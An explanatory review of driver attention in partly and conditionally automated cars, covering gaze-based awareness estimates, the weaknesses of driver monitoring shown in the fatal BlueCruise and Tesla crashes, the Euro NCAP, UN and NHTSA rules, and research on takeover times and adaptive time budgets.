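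A gaze model might mark 100 objects as seen and 100 as unseen, when drivers can locate 80 of those marked seen and 40 of those marked unseen. The estimate is informative, but if the car warned about every object marked unseen, 40 of the 100 warnings would be about something the driver already knew. It would also fail to warn about the 20 objects marked seen that the driver couldn't locate.

Freeze-probe answers aren't a perfect standard either. They depend on memory, so a driver may have reacted properly to a car but forgotten it before the question. A driver can also guess that there was a car behind because there usually is one. People who are questioned repeatedly may start memorising the scene instead of driving normally. The method is also limited to simulators and recorded video, because real traffic can't be paused.

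### Where drivers look when the car drives

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, *Human Factors*, May 2026) measured gaze in a simulated Level 3 car. Thirty-four people wore eye-tracking glasses and sat in a real Peugeot 308 facing a wide screen. They switched between manual and automated driving several times. A tablet showed them the speed limit, upcoming events such as roadworks and whether automated driving was available. Unlike participants in most earlier studies, they had no film, game or other side task.

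The paper's own statistical test doesn't support its conclusion that drivers looked at the road scene more in manual mode than in automated mode (p = 0.506), and the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. The clear differences between the modes were in how much drivers looked at things inside the car. In automated mode, they spent about 1.6 times as much of their time looking at the tablet as in manual mode, and about a third as much looking at the speedometer. When control passed in either direction, the share of time they spent looking at the tablet was more than five times as high as in automated mode. During takeovers, the share they spent looking at the road scene was about a third lower than in automated mode, so the tablet may have drawn their eyes from the road just when they needed to look outside.

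Other studies have found a large drop in attention to the road. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024) measured drivers' gaze on public roads. The share directed at the road fell from 75.4% in manual driving to 41.2% in automated driving. They also cite a simulator study in which drivers were free to do other things and the share fell from 74.5% to 54%. Cai, Demir and colleagues gave drivers no side task, which probably explains much of the difference. They also counted the landscape on either side as part of the road scene, so looking at scenery scored the same as watching traffic. Their automated stretches lasted only minutes, too short for much boredom to set in.

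Drivers who trusted the car more tended to look at the tablet sooner and for longer in automated mode, and to first check the central mirror later. This link is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers measured trust after the drive with a single question, answered on a scale from 1 to 7. They tested 78 effects of trust and found eight significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about four.

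### Gaze as a training signal

A demonstration records what a pilot did, and gaze adds information about what the pilot used to decide. Racing pilots look towards where they are about to fly, and on winding roads drivers' steering follows their gaze by about 0.4 seconds. A policy trained with gaze might therefore learn which parts of an image matter.

Pfeiffer and colleagues tested this in a drone-racing simulator. They trained their gaze-prediction network on recordings of 18 experienced pilots. This network compresses each frame into 475 numbers, which they used as input for a second network that flew the drone. The system doesn't need a pilot's gaze during the flight. Two other controllers differed only in their visual input. One received the raw image of 360,000 numbers, and the other received 40 feature tracks, which are points such as corners that software follows from frame to frame.

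All three controllers learned through DAgger, but the teacher was a program that had access to the drone's exact state and calculated the commands needed to follow a human pilot's flight path. Each controller then flew 18 paths from its training data and 18 new ones, ten times each, on a figure-eight course with ten gates.

| Visual input | Flights completed, familiar paths | Flights completed, new paths |
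|---|---|---|
| Gaze prediction | 88% | 72% |
| Raw image | 61% | 39% |
| Feature tracks | 55% | 58% |

On the new paths, the feature-track controller's commands were closer to the teacher's than the gaze-based controller's were, yet it completed fewer flights.

However, the gain may not come from gaze, because the gaze network had already learned to recognise ordinary objects from a large collection of photographs and it reduced each image to a short description. Pfeiffer and colleagues mention the smaller input as one possible reason for the result. A fairer comparison would include a network of the same size, with the same earlier training, that had learned to find the next gate without human gaze data, since the pilots mostly looked at the next gate in these races. The "new" paths were also on the same course, and all the controllers received the drone's true orientation and speed, which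 a real drone has to estimate.

Recording gaze is expensive, and general-purpose AI models might one day predict it instead. *Towards Physics-informed Spatial Intelligence with Human Priors* (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro a driving image and the driver's attention maps from the previous five frames, and asked for the current map. The earlier maps make this much easier, because gaze often stays in one place between frames. A model's predictions would have to be more accurate than a copy of the previous frame's map before they could replace recordings, especially when the driver's gaze jumps to something new.

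### What gaze does not measure

A driver who is thinking about work can look straight ahead for minutes. The AttenD buffer stays full, and the important objects on the list are marked as seen when the driver's eyes pass over them, even if the driver doesn't notice them. Cai, Demir and colleagues propose adding heart-rate and brain measurements to estimate mental workload, and Ahlström and colleagues suggest having drivers think aloud. These methods may help in a laboratory, but few commuters would wear electrodes, and thinking aloud interrupts the train of thought that researchers want to observe.

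Peripheral vision causes the opposite error, in which an awareness estimate based on gaze marks some things as unseen that the driver has noticed. Peripheral vision may provide much of what a driver needs, but Ahlström and colleagues know of no way to measure it directly in real traffic. A car could allow for this by assuming that drivers notice large, moving objects near where they are looking, but it would then miss some cases where the driver hadn't noticed one.

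People also differ in how much they take in at a glance, so an experienced driver may need one look at a junction where a novice needs three. *A Link Between Attentional Function, Effective Eye Movements, and Driving Ability* compared drivers' scores on attention tasks with their use of mirrors. Overall mirror use had no strong relationship with the scores, but on a country highway the better performers spent more time looking at the passenger-side mirror, with a correlation of 0.58 on one task and 0.40 on another. A system could learn each driver's habits and flag departures from them, but it would not warn a driver who always neglects that mirror.

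## Keeping a supervising driver attentive

At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for the moments when it gets something wrong. In a good system those moments are rare, so the driver has little to do and a phone within reach. How often a mistake goes uncaught depends on both of them:

uncaught mistakes per mile = mistakes per mile × chance that the driver is not paying attention

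Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver is inattentive a tenth of the time. One mistake then goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. An update cuts the mistakes to one every 50,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and is now inattentive half the time. One mistake still goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. This calculation assumes that lapses and mistakes are unrelated, so it overstates the danger for a driver who puts the phone away in heavy traffic.

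Carmakers know about some of these mistakes in advance. BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, allows hands-free driving on mapped motorways. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), above 65 miles an hour its cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and Ford worried about sudden, needless braking in fast traffic. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react to a stationary car at high speed in the dark. That leaves the driver as the only protection, but the owner's manual doesn't mention the 65-mile-an-hour limit.

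### Vigilance and complacency

Vigilance decrement is the decline in people's ability to notice rare events the longer they watch for them, as in Bainbridge's half-hour limit. Complacency means checking a machine less because it has nearly always been right. In a 1993 laboratory experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two tasks by hand while automation handled a third. People missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant than when it varied, and the difference appeared after about 20 minutes. People who only had to watch the automation caught its failures very well, so complacency seems to depend partly on having something else to do.

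Drivers supervising a Level 2 system usually find something else to do. The NTSB reviewed studies on real roads, which found that drivers using these systems handled phones and screens more, and looked away from the road for longer, than when driving manually. In one of these studies, from 2025, drivers did other things considerably more with a later version of a carmaker's system than with the earlier one. The later version could steer for longer without a break.

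The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, surveyed owners of Level 2 cars from three manufacturers. Owners of all three makes said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and thought this was safer than doing them while driving by hand. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across the makes. Some of that gap may come from differences between the people who buy each make, but the most comfortable owners also reported doing the most other things while driving.

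Having too little to do also makes people tired. Huysamen, Collins and Wardle (2021) concluded in *General Safety Regulation*, a study for the European Commission, that automated driving is likely to cause "passive fatigue", which makes people drive worse afterwards and judge their own fitness to drive less accurately. Other activities may counteract this fatigue by keeping the person alert. The study was about Levels 3 and 4, where the person may look away. At Level 2, reading a message might keep a driver awake, but it also takes their eyes off the road.

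Watching the road isn't always enough. In a 2018 test-track study by Victor and colleagues, 21 of 76 drivers hit a stationary car or a large bag while looking straight at it. The researchers had told them about the system's limits and reminded them to supervise it. The drivers saw the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it.

### From the sensor to the lockout

A monitoring system has to measure something about the driver, decide whether the measurement indicates a lapse, and then either get the driver's attention back or act without the driver, and it can fail at each stage.

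The older kind of sensor measures torque, the twisting force of a hand on the steering wheel. In hands-on mode, BlueCruise shows a warning after 15 seconds without torque. But a sleeping driver's hand hanging from one side of the wheel can produce torque, as can a weight strapped to the rim, and a light, even grip may produce none. Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes before a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, and detected torque for a total of 25 seconds.

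A camera gives more direct evidence. Ford mounts one on the steering column, and software uses the driver's head position and eyes to assign each glance to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. Cameras can also estimate drowsiness, commonly from the share of the past minute in which the eyelids covered at least 80% of the pupils. This measure separates long closures from ordinary blinks. BlueCruise did not use its camera to detect drowsiness. A different Ford feature infers drowsiness from uneven steering, so it works only when the driver is steering.

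Tesla's camera-based monitoring does not activate in poor light, when something covers the camera, or when sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, according to the owner's manual, as reported by Digital Trends. Some owners have reportedly fooled it with plastic doll heads. In July 2026, somebody filmed a Tesla driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 kilometres an hour on a Canadian highway with two children in the car. In November, Ottawa police charged another Tesla driver with careless driving after an officer saw the driver sleeping in rush-hour traffic, according to Global News' *Tesla driver found asleep on Highway 417 during Ottawa rush hour*.

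The software then needs a rule for what counts as a lapse. BlueCruise used a timer that triggered a warning after the driver had looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second look at the road reset it. A driver could therefore look at a phone for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for an hour without getting a warning, despite spending 96% of the time looking at the phone.

The warnings then escalate. A BlueCruise driver who was looking at the instruments first saw a message there, and three seconds later also heard a chime. A driver looking anywhere else got both at once. If the driver still didn't respond, the car added a continuous sound and a vibration, and finally braked. It slowed to 10 kilometres an hour if it could detect the lane lines and the lane ahead was clear, and stopped if it couldn't detect the lines. This protects a driver who has fainted, but it puts a very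 slow or stationary car in a motorway lane, and another car using BlueCruise may not respond to that kind of obstacle.

A lockout suspends the assistance when a driver keeps ignoring the warnings. Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States in December 2023 because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. The software update let the car suspend Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay engaged. A lockout only works on lapses that the earlier stages detect, so a driver who fools the camera will not trigger it.

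### Missed lapses and false alarms

A driver monitor that warns sooner catches more lapses, but it also warns more often when the driver is paying attention. Suppose a month of commuting contains 1,000 short stretches of assisted driving, and the driver is inattentive in 50 of them. A monitor that warns later catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 38 of the other 950, so about half of its 78 warnings are false. One that warns sooner catches 48 but wrongly flags 95, so about two-thirds of its 143 warnings are false.

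Drivers who get many false warnings learn to silence them without thinking, or buy a weight for the wheel to fool the sensor. The monitor then stops working for real lapses too. Torque sensors seem especially prone to false warnings. In a 2025 study of only 14 drivers by Mueller and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, participants got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or roughly every three minutes at 60 miles an hour. They had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of these warnings.

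A missed lapse usually does no harm because the car happens to be driving well at the time, but when it isn't, people can die. Carmakers hear from customers annoyed by false alarms every day but never hear about most missed lapses, so they face commercial pressure to make the monitoring more lenient. Elon Musk has promoted one update to Tesla's Full Self-Driving on the grounds that it "nags" drivers less, according to SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*. That might mean fewer false alarms or more missed lapses, and nobody can tell which without data on what the drivers were doing.

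### The BlueCruise crashes

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 75 miles an hour in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda had stopped in that lane. The car in front of the Ford swerved around it, but neither the Ford's driver nor the system braked or steered. The Ford hit the Honda, and the Honda's driver died.

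The driver of the Ford had been following directions to a charging station. NTSB recovered a record of where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Where he looked | Duration |
|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Central screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

Each look at the road reset the timer, and the system classified the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence. It had warned him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, both times after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB estimated that he had spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from the road.

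The AttenD buffer, which drains while a driver looks away and refills gradually, would have done better. Even a buffer that was full five seconds before the crash would have run out 2.3 seconds before impact. The Honda was then about 77 metres away, too close to stop from that speed but far enough to brake hard or swerve.

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, another Mach-E in hands-free mode drove into two stationary cars in a Philadelphia work zone and killed both drivers. It was travelling at 72 miles an hour in a 45 zone, and its driver was impaired by alcohol. For the last five seconds before the crash, the system recorded her as looking at the windscreen, but an image from the car's camera showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later had someone sit in an identical car and look at a phone held in that position. The system classified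 every look at the phone as a look at the windscreen, because the camera could not detect anything between the top of the wheel and the glass.

The NTSB gave each driver's failure to respond as the probable cause and linked it to overreliance on the automation. It also listed the Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor in the San Antonio crash. In the Philadelphia case, it criticised Ford for letting the system run so far above the speed limit, even in a work zone. We cannot tell from these crashes how often BlueCruise drivers are this inattentive on trips that end safely.

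### Fairfield and the Tesla investigations

Just before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, drove at motorway speed through flares and cones that closed four lanes and hit a parked patrol car. The crash seriously injured two officers inside, and two others ran clear, according to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*. CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield* reported that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep and the car was in Full Self-Driving mode. Investigators said he was not drunk.

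His statement is still the main evidence that the system was on. Digital Trends noted that investigators had not independently confirmed it, and no vehicle data that could settle the question had become public by early December. If the system was on, the car failed to respond to a closed road, and its monitoring either missed that the driver was asleep or failed to wake him. Otherwise, this was an ordinary case of falling asleep at the wheel.

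On 31 May, a Tesla hit an overturned lorry near Naples, Florida, and three people died. Tesla reported the automation status as "Verified Engaged" to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, according to UA.News' *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed*. But the company withheld the software version and the description of the crash as confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the driver was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

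NHTSA began investigating Tesla's systems in August 2021 with an inquiry into 11 crashes at emergency scenes much like the one in Fairfield. In April 2024 it began checking whether the 2023 recall had worked, because some updated cars had also crashed. It is also investigating traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving, in an inquiry that covers 2.88 million vehicles.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a third inquiry, covering about 3.2 million vehicles, to an engineering analysis. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that the agency takes this step when it has enough information to suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant. NHTSA is examining whether Full Self-Driving recognises when glare, fog or dust has degraded its cameras and warns the driver in time. The warning matters because a driver may see the road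 well enough through fog and not realise that the car can't.

### What the rules require

Europe already has stricter standards than the ones Ford's 2022 system met. Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, requires eye-tracking cameras for its top ratings. NTSB compared its current protocol, from October 2025, with the cars in the two crashes:

| | BlueCruise in the 2022 cars | Euro NCAP |
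|---|---|---|
| Warning for one long look away | After 5 s | After 3 s |
| Warning for repeated short looks | None | After a total of 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The San Antonio driver would have got his earlier warnings sooner under these rules. He might also have got another in the last five seconds, but that depends on when he had last looked at the road for two full seconds, which the record does not show.

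Euro NCAP's protocol is voluntary, but European Union law has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. These warnings must work in manual driving as well as at Level 2. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, governs Level 2 systems in countries that apply it, including EU members. It requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement and escalate its warnings when the driver disengages.

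The Dutch vehicle authority gave Tesla's Full Self-Driving provisional approval in April 2026, and an EU-wide vote could come as early as December. A Swedish transport authority has recommended voting against approval unless Tesla stops the system from exceeding speed limits, according to Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026). China's mandatory Level 2 standard takes effect in January 2027.

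The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring. NHTSA presented early results of its research in November 2025. In March 2026 NTSB, which can only make recommendations, urged NHTSA to require monitoring that counts repeated short glances and can distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. American buyers can consult ratings from IIHS and Consumer Reports, but they disagree about some cars. Both rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makes' systems.

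### Can people do this job?

Supporters of better monitoring can point out that most of the failures in these crashes have known remedies. A longer reset would have closed the loophole in San Antonio, and a camera in a different place might have detected the phone in Philadelphia. Closed eyelids are also much easier to recognise than a wandering mind, so there is little excuse for letting a car drive on with a sleeping person at the wheel. The system could be blocked from starting when the car can't detect the driver's eyes. This would close the most obvious gap, though it would annoy people who like to drive in sunglasses.

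The San Antonio driver is also good evidence for the other side. He got two warnings within half a minute and looked up both times, but he went back to the screen instead of supervising the car. The drivers in Victor's study were already looking at the obstacle, so a gaze warning would have had nothing to correct. Huysamen and colleagues found in 2021 that no technology could reliably monitor whether a person was mentally attentive, and production systems still mostly measure eyes and hands.

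Some critics go further and argue that the supervising driver's role exists partly to absorb blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator of an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little real control over, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447.

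The Philadelphia crash is a weak example of this because the driver was drunk and had chosen to drive 27 miles an hour over the limit. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending when Newsday reported on it. The San Antonio crash is a much better example. The NTSB listed the driver's failure first, even though he was sober, his car had a blind spot that the manual did not mention, and its monitoring system classified him as attentive until the moment of impact.

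The carmaker sometimes shares the blame with the driver, however. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. A large payment gives carmakers a reason to improve their systems, but it comes years after the crash and only if somebody sues.

Crash statistics could show whether supervision works well enough in practice, but the American records are poor. Tesla reported 264 crashes involving its driver assistance in September 2026, the highest monthly figure by Electrek's count. Without the miles driven, it is unclear whether the systems are becoming more dangerous or just being used more. Carmakers also differ in how they learn about crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. A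 company with better data links will therefore look worse than one that hears about fewer of its crashes.

Insurers' data is more useful. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, who leads vehicle research at IIHS, said the institute sees no benefit from technology such as adaptive cruise control and lane centring, the two components of a basic Level 2 system. But systems that warn of an imminent collision or brake for it cut front-to-rear crashes by half. The lack of a measured benefit doesn't show that Level 2 systems cause harm, and a newer system such as Full Self-Driving could differ from the average. But if a car that steers and a person who watches were much safer together than a person driving alone, the data should show some benefit by now.

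With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine monitors for the rare moment when the person fails, which it can do for hours without its performance declining. Level 2 reverses these roles, so the person has to do the monitoring. A car can have both, but Ford let drivers keep using BlueCruise with emergency braking switched off. The NTSB has asked Ford to change that in new vehicles. The change would not have saved anyone in the San Antonio or Philadelphia crashes, because neither Ford driver had switched emergency braking off and it didn't brake in either crash.

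## Handing control back to a driver

A Level 3 car lets the driver read or watch a film, then signals them to take over when it approaches something it can't handle. The driver doesn't have to watch the road for hours, so the vigilance problem of Level 2 mostly goes away. The difficulty instead comes in the few seconds after the signal, when a driver who hasn't been following the traffic has to start driving.

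### From the request to steady driving

Suppose a car is driving itself at 100 kilometres an hour on a motorway and two crashed cars are blocking its lane. A takeover goes roughly like this:

1. The car detects the blocked lane and works out that it can't get past by itself.
2. It issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message, and keeps driving.
3. The driver looks up from the film.
4. The driver puts their hands on the wheel and a foot near the pedals.
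5. The driver works out that the lane is blocked and that a van is coming up in the next one.
6. The driver decides whether to brake or to move over.
7. The driver changes lanes and steadies the car.

These steps overlap, and people can skip some of them. Step 4 is largely a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready barely changed between situations. Step 5 takes longer, because people can need several seconds to understand a road scene and anticipate what comes next. So a driver can be holding the wheel two seconds after the request without knowing about the van.

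For this reason, the review defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, rather than to when their hands reach the wheel. Researchers usually count an input as conscious if the driver turns the wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. This is an improvement, although a startled driver can also turn the wheel that far without meaning to.

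The takeover buffer is whatever remains of the time budget after that:

buffer = time budget − takeover time

If the time budget is seven seconds and the driver takes over in three, four seconds are left to change lanes. If the budget is five seconds and the takeover takes six, the buffer is minus one second, so the car reaches its limit before the driver has taken over. In the simulator used for *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), the automation stayed on until the driver pressed a button or the car reached its limit, seven seconds after the request. The driver then had to get out of the hazard manually.

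### How long people take

The largest collection of evidence is a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues. According to Liang and colleagues, the average takeover times in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) found a similar spread among individual drivers in a simulator, who took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent and they could do so at their own pace.

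Much of this variation comes from the situation. People respond faster when a collision looks imminent, and more slowly when they are doing something mentally demanding. In one experiment covered by the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone made little difference. In another experiment, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a purely visual request and 1.88 when the car also vibrated. The evidence on age is mixed. In one study, older drivers took longer than younger ones to respond after reading (4.33 seconds against 3.61), but another study found no significant difference.

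Takeovers look much faster on real roads than in simulators. Four companies testing automated cars in California reported 1,143 takeovers, with company averages ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn that simulator results may therefore not carry over to real cars. However, the people in those cars were test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are weak evidence of how quickly someone looking at a phone would take over.

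People also use some of the extra time they are given. In a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, drivers given five seconds to take over did so after 2.10 seconds on average, and those given seven seconds did so after 2.89. Takeover time therefore depends partly on the time allowed, which makes it awkward to decide how much time to allow by measuring takeover times.

### Why an average is a poor guide

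Most takeover times are fairly short, but a few are much longer. As an illustration, suppose they follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve) with a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.6. These values are invented, but they give a mean of 3.0 seconds, close to what many experiments find. Suppose also that steering around the obstacle takes three seconds.

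| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet acted when it ends | Drivers with less than three seconds left to steer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 12% | 65% |
| 7 s | 4% | 22% |
| 10 s | 1% | 4% |

If drivers had seven seconds to take over, one in 25 would not have touched the controls when the time ran out, and more than a fifth would have too little time left for the manoeuvre, even though seven seconds is more than twice as long as the average driver needs. With ten seconds, a carmaker whose customers made 100,000 takeovers a year could still expect about 1,000 in which the driver did nothing in time.

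### Driving off with the phone still in hand

A driver can take over quickly but badly. *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a study for the Department for Transport, tested members of the British public in driving simulators at University College London and Loughborough University, and analysed results from 87 of them. The simulated car drove itself for two to four minutes while participants watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. It then issued a takeover request, either because roadworks were coming up or because a traffic jam had cleared. The researchers told participants to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe to do so.

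With nothing else to do, participants took 3.1 to 3.6 seconds on average to take over, depending on the site and the situation. After playing Tetris, they took 4.6 seconds in London and 5.3 in Loughborough. The fastest single takeover was 0.7 seconds, by someone drinking water, and the slowest was 24.4 seconds, by someone reading a magazine. The same people tended to respond slowly whatever they had been doing.

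Many of the drivers who took over quickly had not stopped what they were doing. In London, only 12% of those playing Tetris and 16% of those watching a film had fully stopped by the time they were driving. The game's music kept playing on the passenger seat, and drivers kept glancing at it or reaching over to turn it off. In contrast, more than 90% of those reading a magazine put it away. After taking over, participants mostly looked at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors, so they probably knew little about what was behind them.

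At Loughborough, 83% of the Tetris players put the phone away, compared with 12% in London. In London, any touch of the wheel or pedals ended the automated driving, whereas at Loughborough participants had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control. Having to say they were ready may have prompted people to get ready. Only 24 of the 87 participants were at Loughborough, and the simulators differed too, so this explanation needs a proper experiment. The experiment would be cheap to run, and a confirmation step would be easy to build into a car.

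Some participants took longer than the ten seconds that current rules allow, but they didn't know about the limit and nothing bad happened if they missed it. The study therefore can't show how often drivers would miss it on a real road. The automated stretches were also very short, and someone who has been watching a film for an hour may be slower or asleep.

### Time budgets that adapt

If people differ this much, one budget for everybody will be too short for some and needlessly long for others. Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, proposes that the car predict how long this driver will take in this situation and add a buffer:

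time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

This can only work when the car can identify the problem well in advance, as with roadworks or the end of a mapped stretch. If an object falls off a lorry 50 metres ahead, there is no handover time to adjust, and the car has to respond on its own.

The evidence comes from 57 drivers who each went through nine takeovers in a simulator, with seven seconds allowed for each. Traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the drivers did memory tasks of varying difficulty until the takeover request came. Two crashed vehicles then blocked their lane. After each takeover, the drivers rated how demanding it had been and how capable they had felt, on scales from 1 to 5. Liang defines spare capacity as the capability rating minus the demand rating.

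Spare capacity predicted takeover time better than anything about the driver. A model that used 13 characteristics, including age, mileage, driving style and trust in automation, explained only about 1% of the variation in takeover times. Spare capacity alone explained 13%, and adding the 13 characteristics to it made no significant difference. These results first appeared in *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (2025). When Liang grouped the takeovers by spare capacity and averaged each group, the averages fell almost on a straight line:

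average takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

A group with a spare capacity of +2 would take about 2.4 seconds on average, and a group with −2 about 3.7. The line fits the groups very well but predicts any one driver's time poorly, because it leaves 87% of the variation between takeovers unexplained. The model's typical error was about 1.2 seconds.

A more basic problem is that the drivers gave their ratings after the takeover, whereas a car would need them beforehand. A driver who had just struggled to take over would also be likely to report having felt overloaded, so the slow takeover may partly explain the ratings. Liang recommends developing sensors that estimate spare capacity in real time. The British results suggest that a car could more simply learn from a driver's own record, since the slow responders there tended to be slow repeatedly.

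To choose the buffer, Liang compared the quality of takeovers with the time drivers had left. Drivers with a buffer of five to six seconds were the most satisfied, felt the least at risk and braked most gently. But every driver had the same seven-second budget, so a six-second buffer means that the driver reacted within about a second. People who react quickly may drive more smoothly for other reasons, and a longer budget might not make a slow driver do the same. Only an experiment that varied the budget could separate the effect of having more time from the effect of being a driver who reacts quickly.

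Liang also asked the drivers how much more or less time they would have liked. Most wanted more than seven seconds. The fastest drivers wanted a buffer of about 6.35 seconds, and the rest about 5.30. The proposed rule adds these buffers to the predicted takeover time, so a driver predicted to take 1.5 seconds would get 7.85, and one predicted to take four would get 9.30. The dissertation is inconsistent about where the buffer should change, giving three seconds in one chapter and two in another. Either way, the time budget drops at the switch, which an engineer would want to smooth out. With the switch at three seconds, a driver predicted to take 3.0 seconds gets 9.35, while a slightly slower one, at 3.1, gets only 8.40.

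The rule's average error against the drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of the fixed seven seconds. But nearly everyone wanted more than seven seconds, and a fixed budget of nine might have done as well. For now, the work supports longer budgets more strongly than adaptive ones. No driver has yet tried a car that adapts its budget in this way.

### When a warning comes too early

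Longer time budgets also have drawbacks. If a car asks for help half a minute before any hazard is visible, a driver watching a film may look up, see an empty road, take the request for a false alarm and go back to the film. Drivers may also put off responding. Liang cites an experiment in which people preferred an interval of seven seconds, and paid more attention to their other task when they had nine.

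Liang and colleagues therefore expect results to improve as the time budget grows, reach a peak and then slowly decline. The studies they collected disagree on where the peak is. One tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and recommended 10, while another tested 3 to 15 seconds and recommended 15. In a third, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15. The harm from too short a budget is also much better established, since it can be a crash, while too long a budget mostly causes inattention and annoyance.

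A car could avoid much of this by giving two warnings. The first would be a notice that roadworks are two kilometres away and the driver will need to take over soon, and the second would be the request to take over. The driver would have time to put the phone down and look around, and would know from the first warning why the road still looks clear.

### Predicting readiness and guiding the eyes

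Two studies for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, aimed to improve takeovers without changing how long drivers had to respond. Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions*, first had 32 people play Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car while sensors recorded their gaze, pupils, heart rate and skin response (tiny changes in sweating that alter how well the skin conducts electricity). They then used software to predict how well each takeover would go from the data recorded in the seconds before it. Predictions were best with about 11 seconds of data. Skin response was the most useful signal, followed by heart rate.

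Sweat was more useful than gaze, which is a little surprising. This is possibly because everyone was playing the same game, so their eyes were mostly in the same place while their alertness varied. Gaze might matter more in ordinary use, where one driver is reading and another is looking out of the window. Most cars also can't measure sweat, while many already have a camera pointed at the driver.

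The second study helped drivers look in the right place. When another vehicle was about to enter the driver's blind spot during a takeover, a red box appeared around the side mirror for four seconds. The box flashed five times a second in one version and stayed steady in the other. Drivers with the flashing box were less likely to hit the second vehicle. The warning addresses what the British drivers neglected, but only 12 people took part, with an average age of 26. The flashing could also draw a driver's eyes away from the obstacle ahead, and the box helps only if the software picks the right hazard.

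With either approach, if the driver seems unready, the car could warn them earlier, slow down to gain time, or stop without handing over control. Slowing down is probably the most reliable option, because it works even if the prediction is wrong.

### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157 is the main international rule for Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads. The first version set a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour, and since 2023 the limit has been 130. While the system is on, the car must do all the driving, including braking or swerving to avoid an imminent collision. It must also keep checking that the driver is in the seat, belted and able to respond, so the driver may not sleep.

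When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues what the regulation calls a transition demand, which it escalates if the driver doesn't react. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally in its lane. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before doing this, unless the car has a serious fault. For events it knows about in advance, it must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching them.

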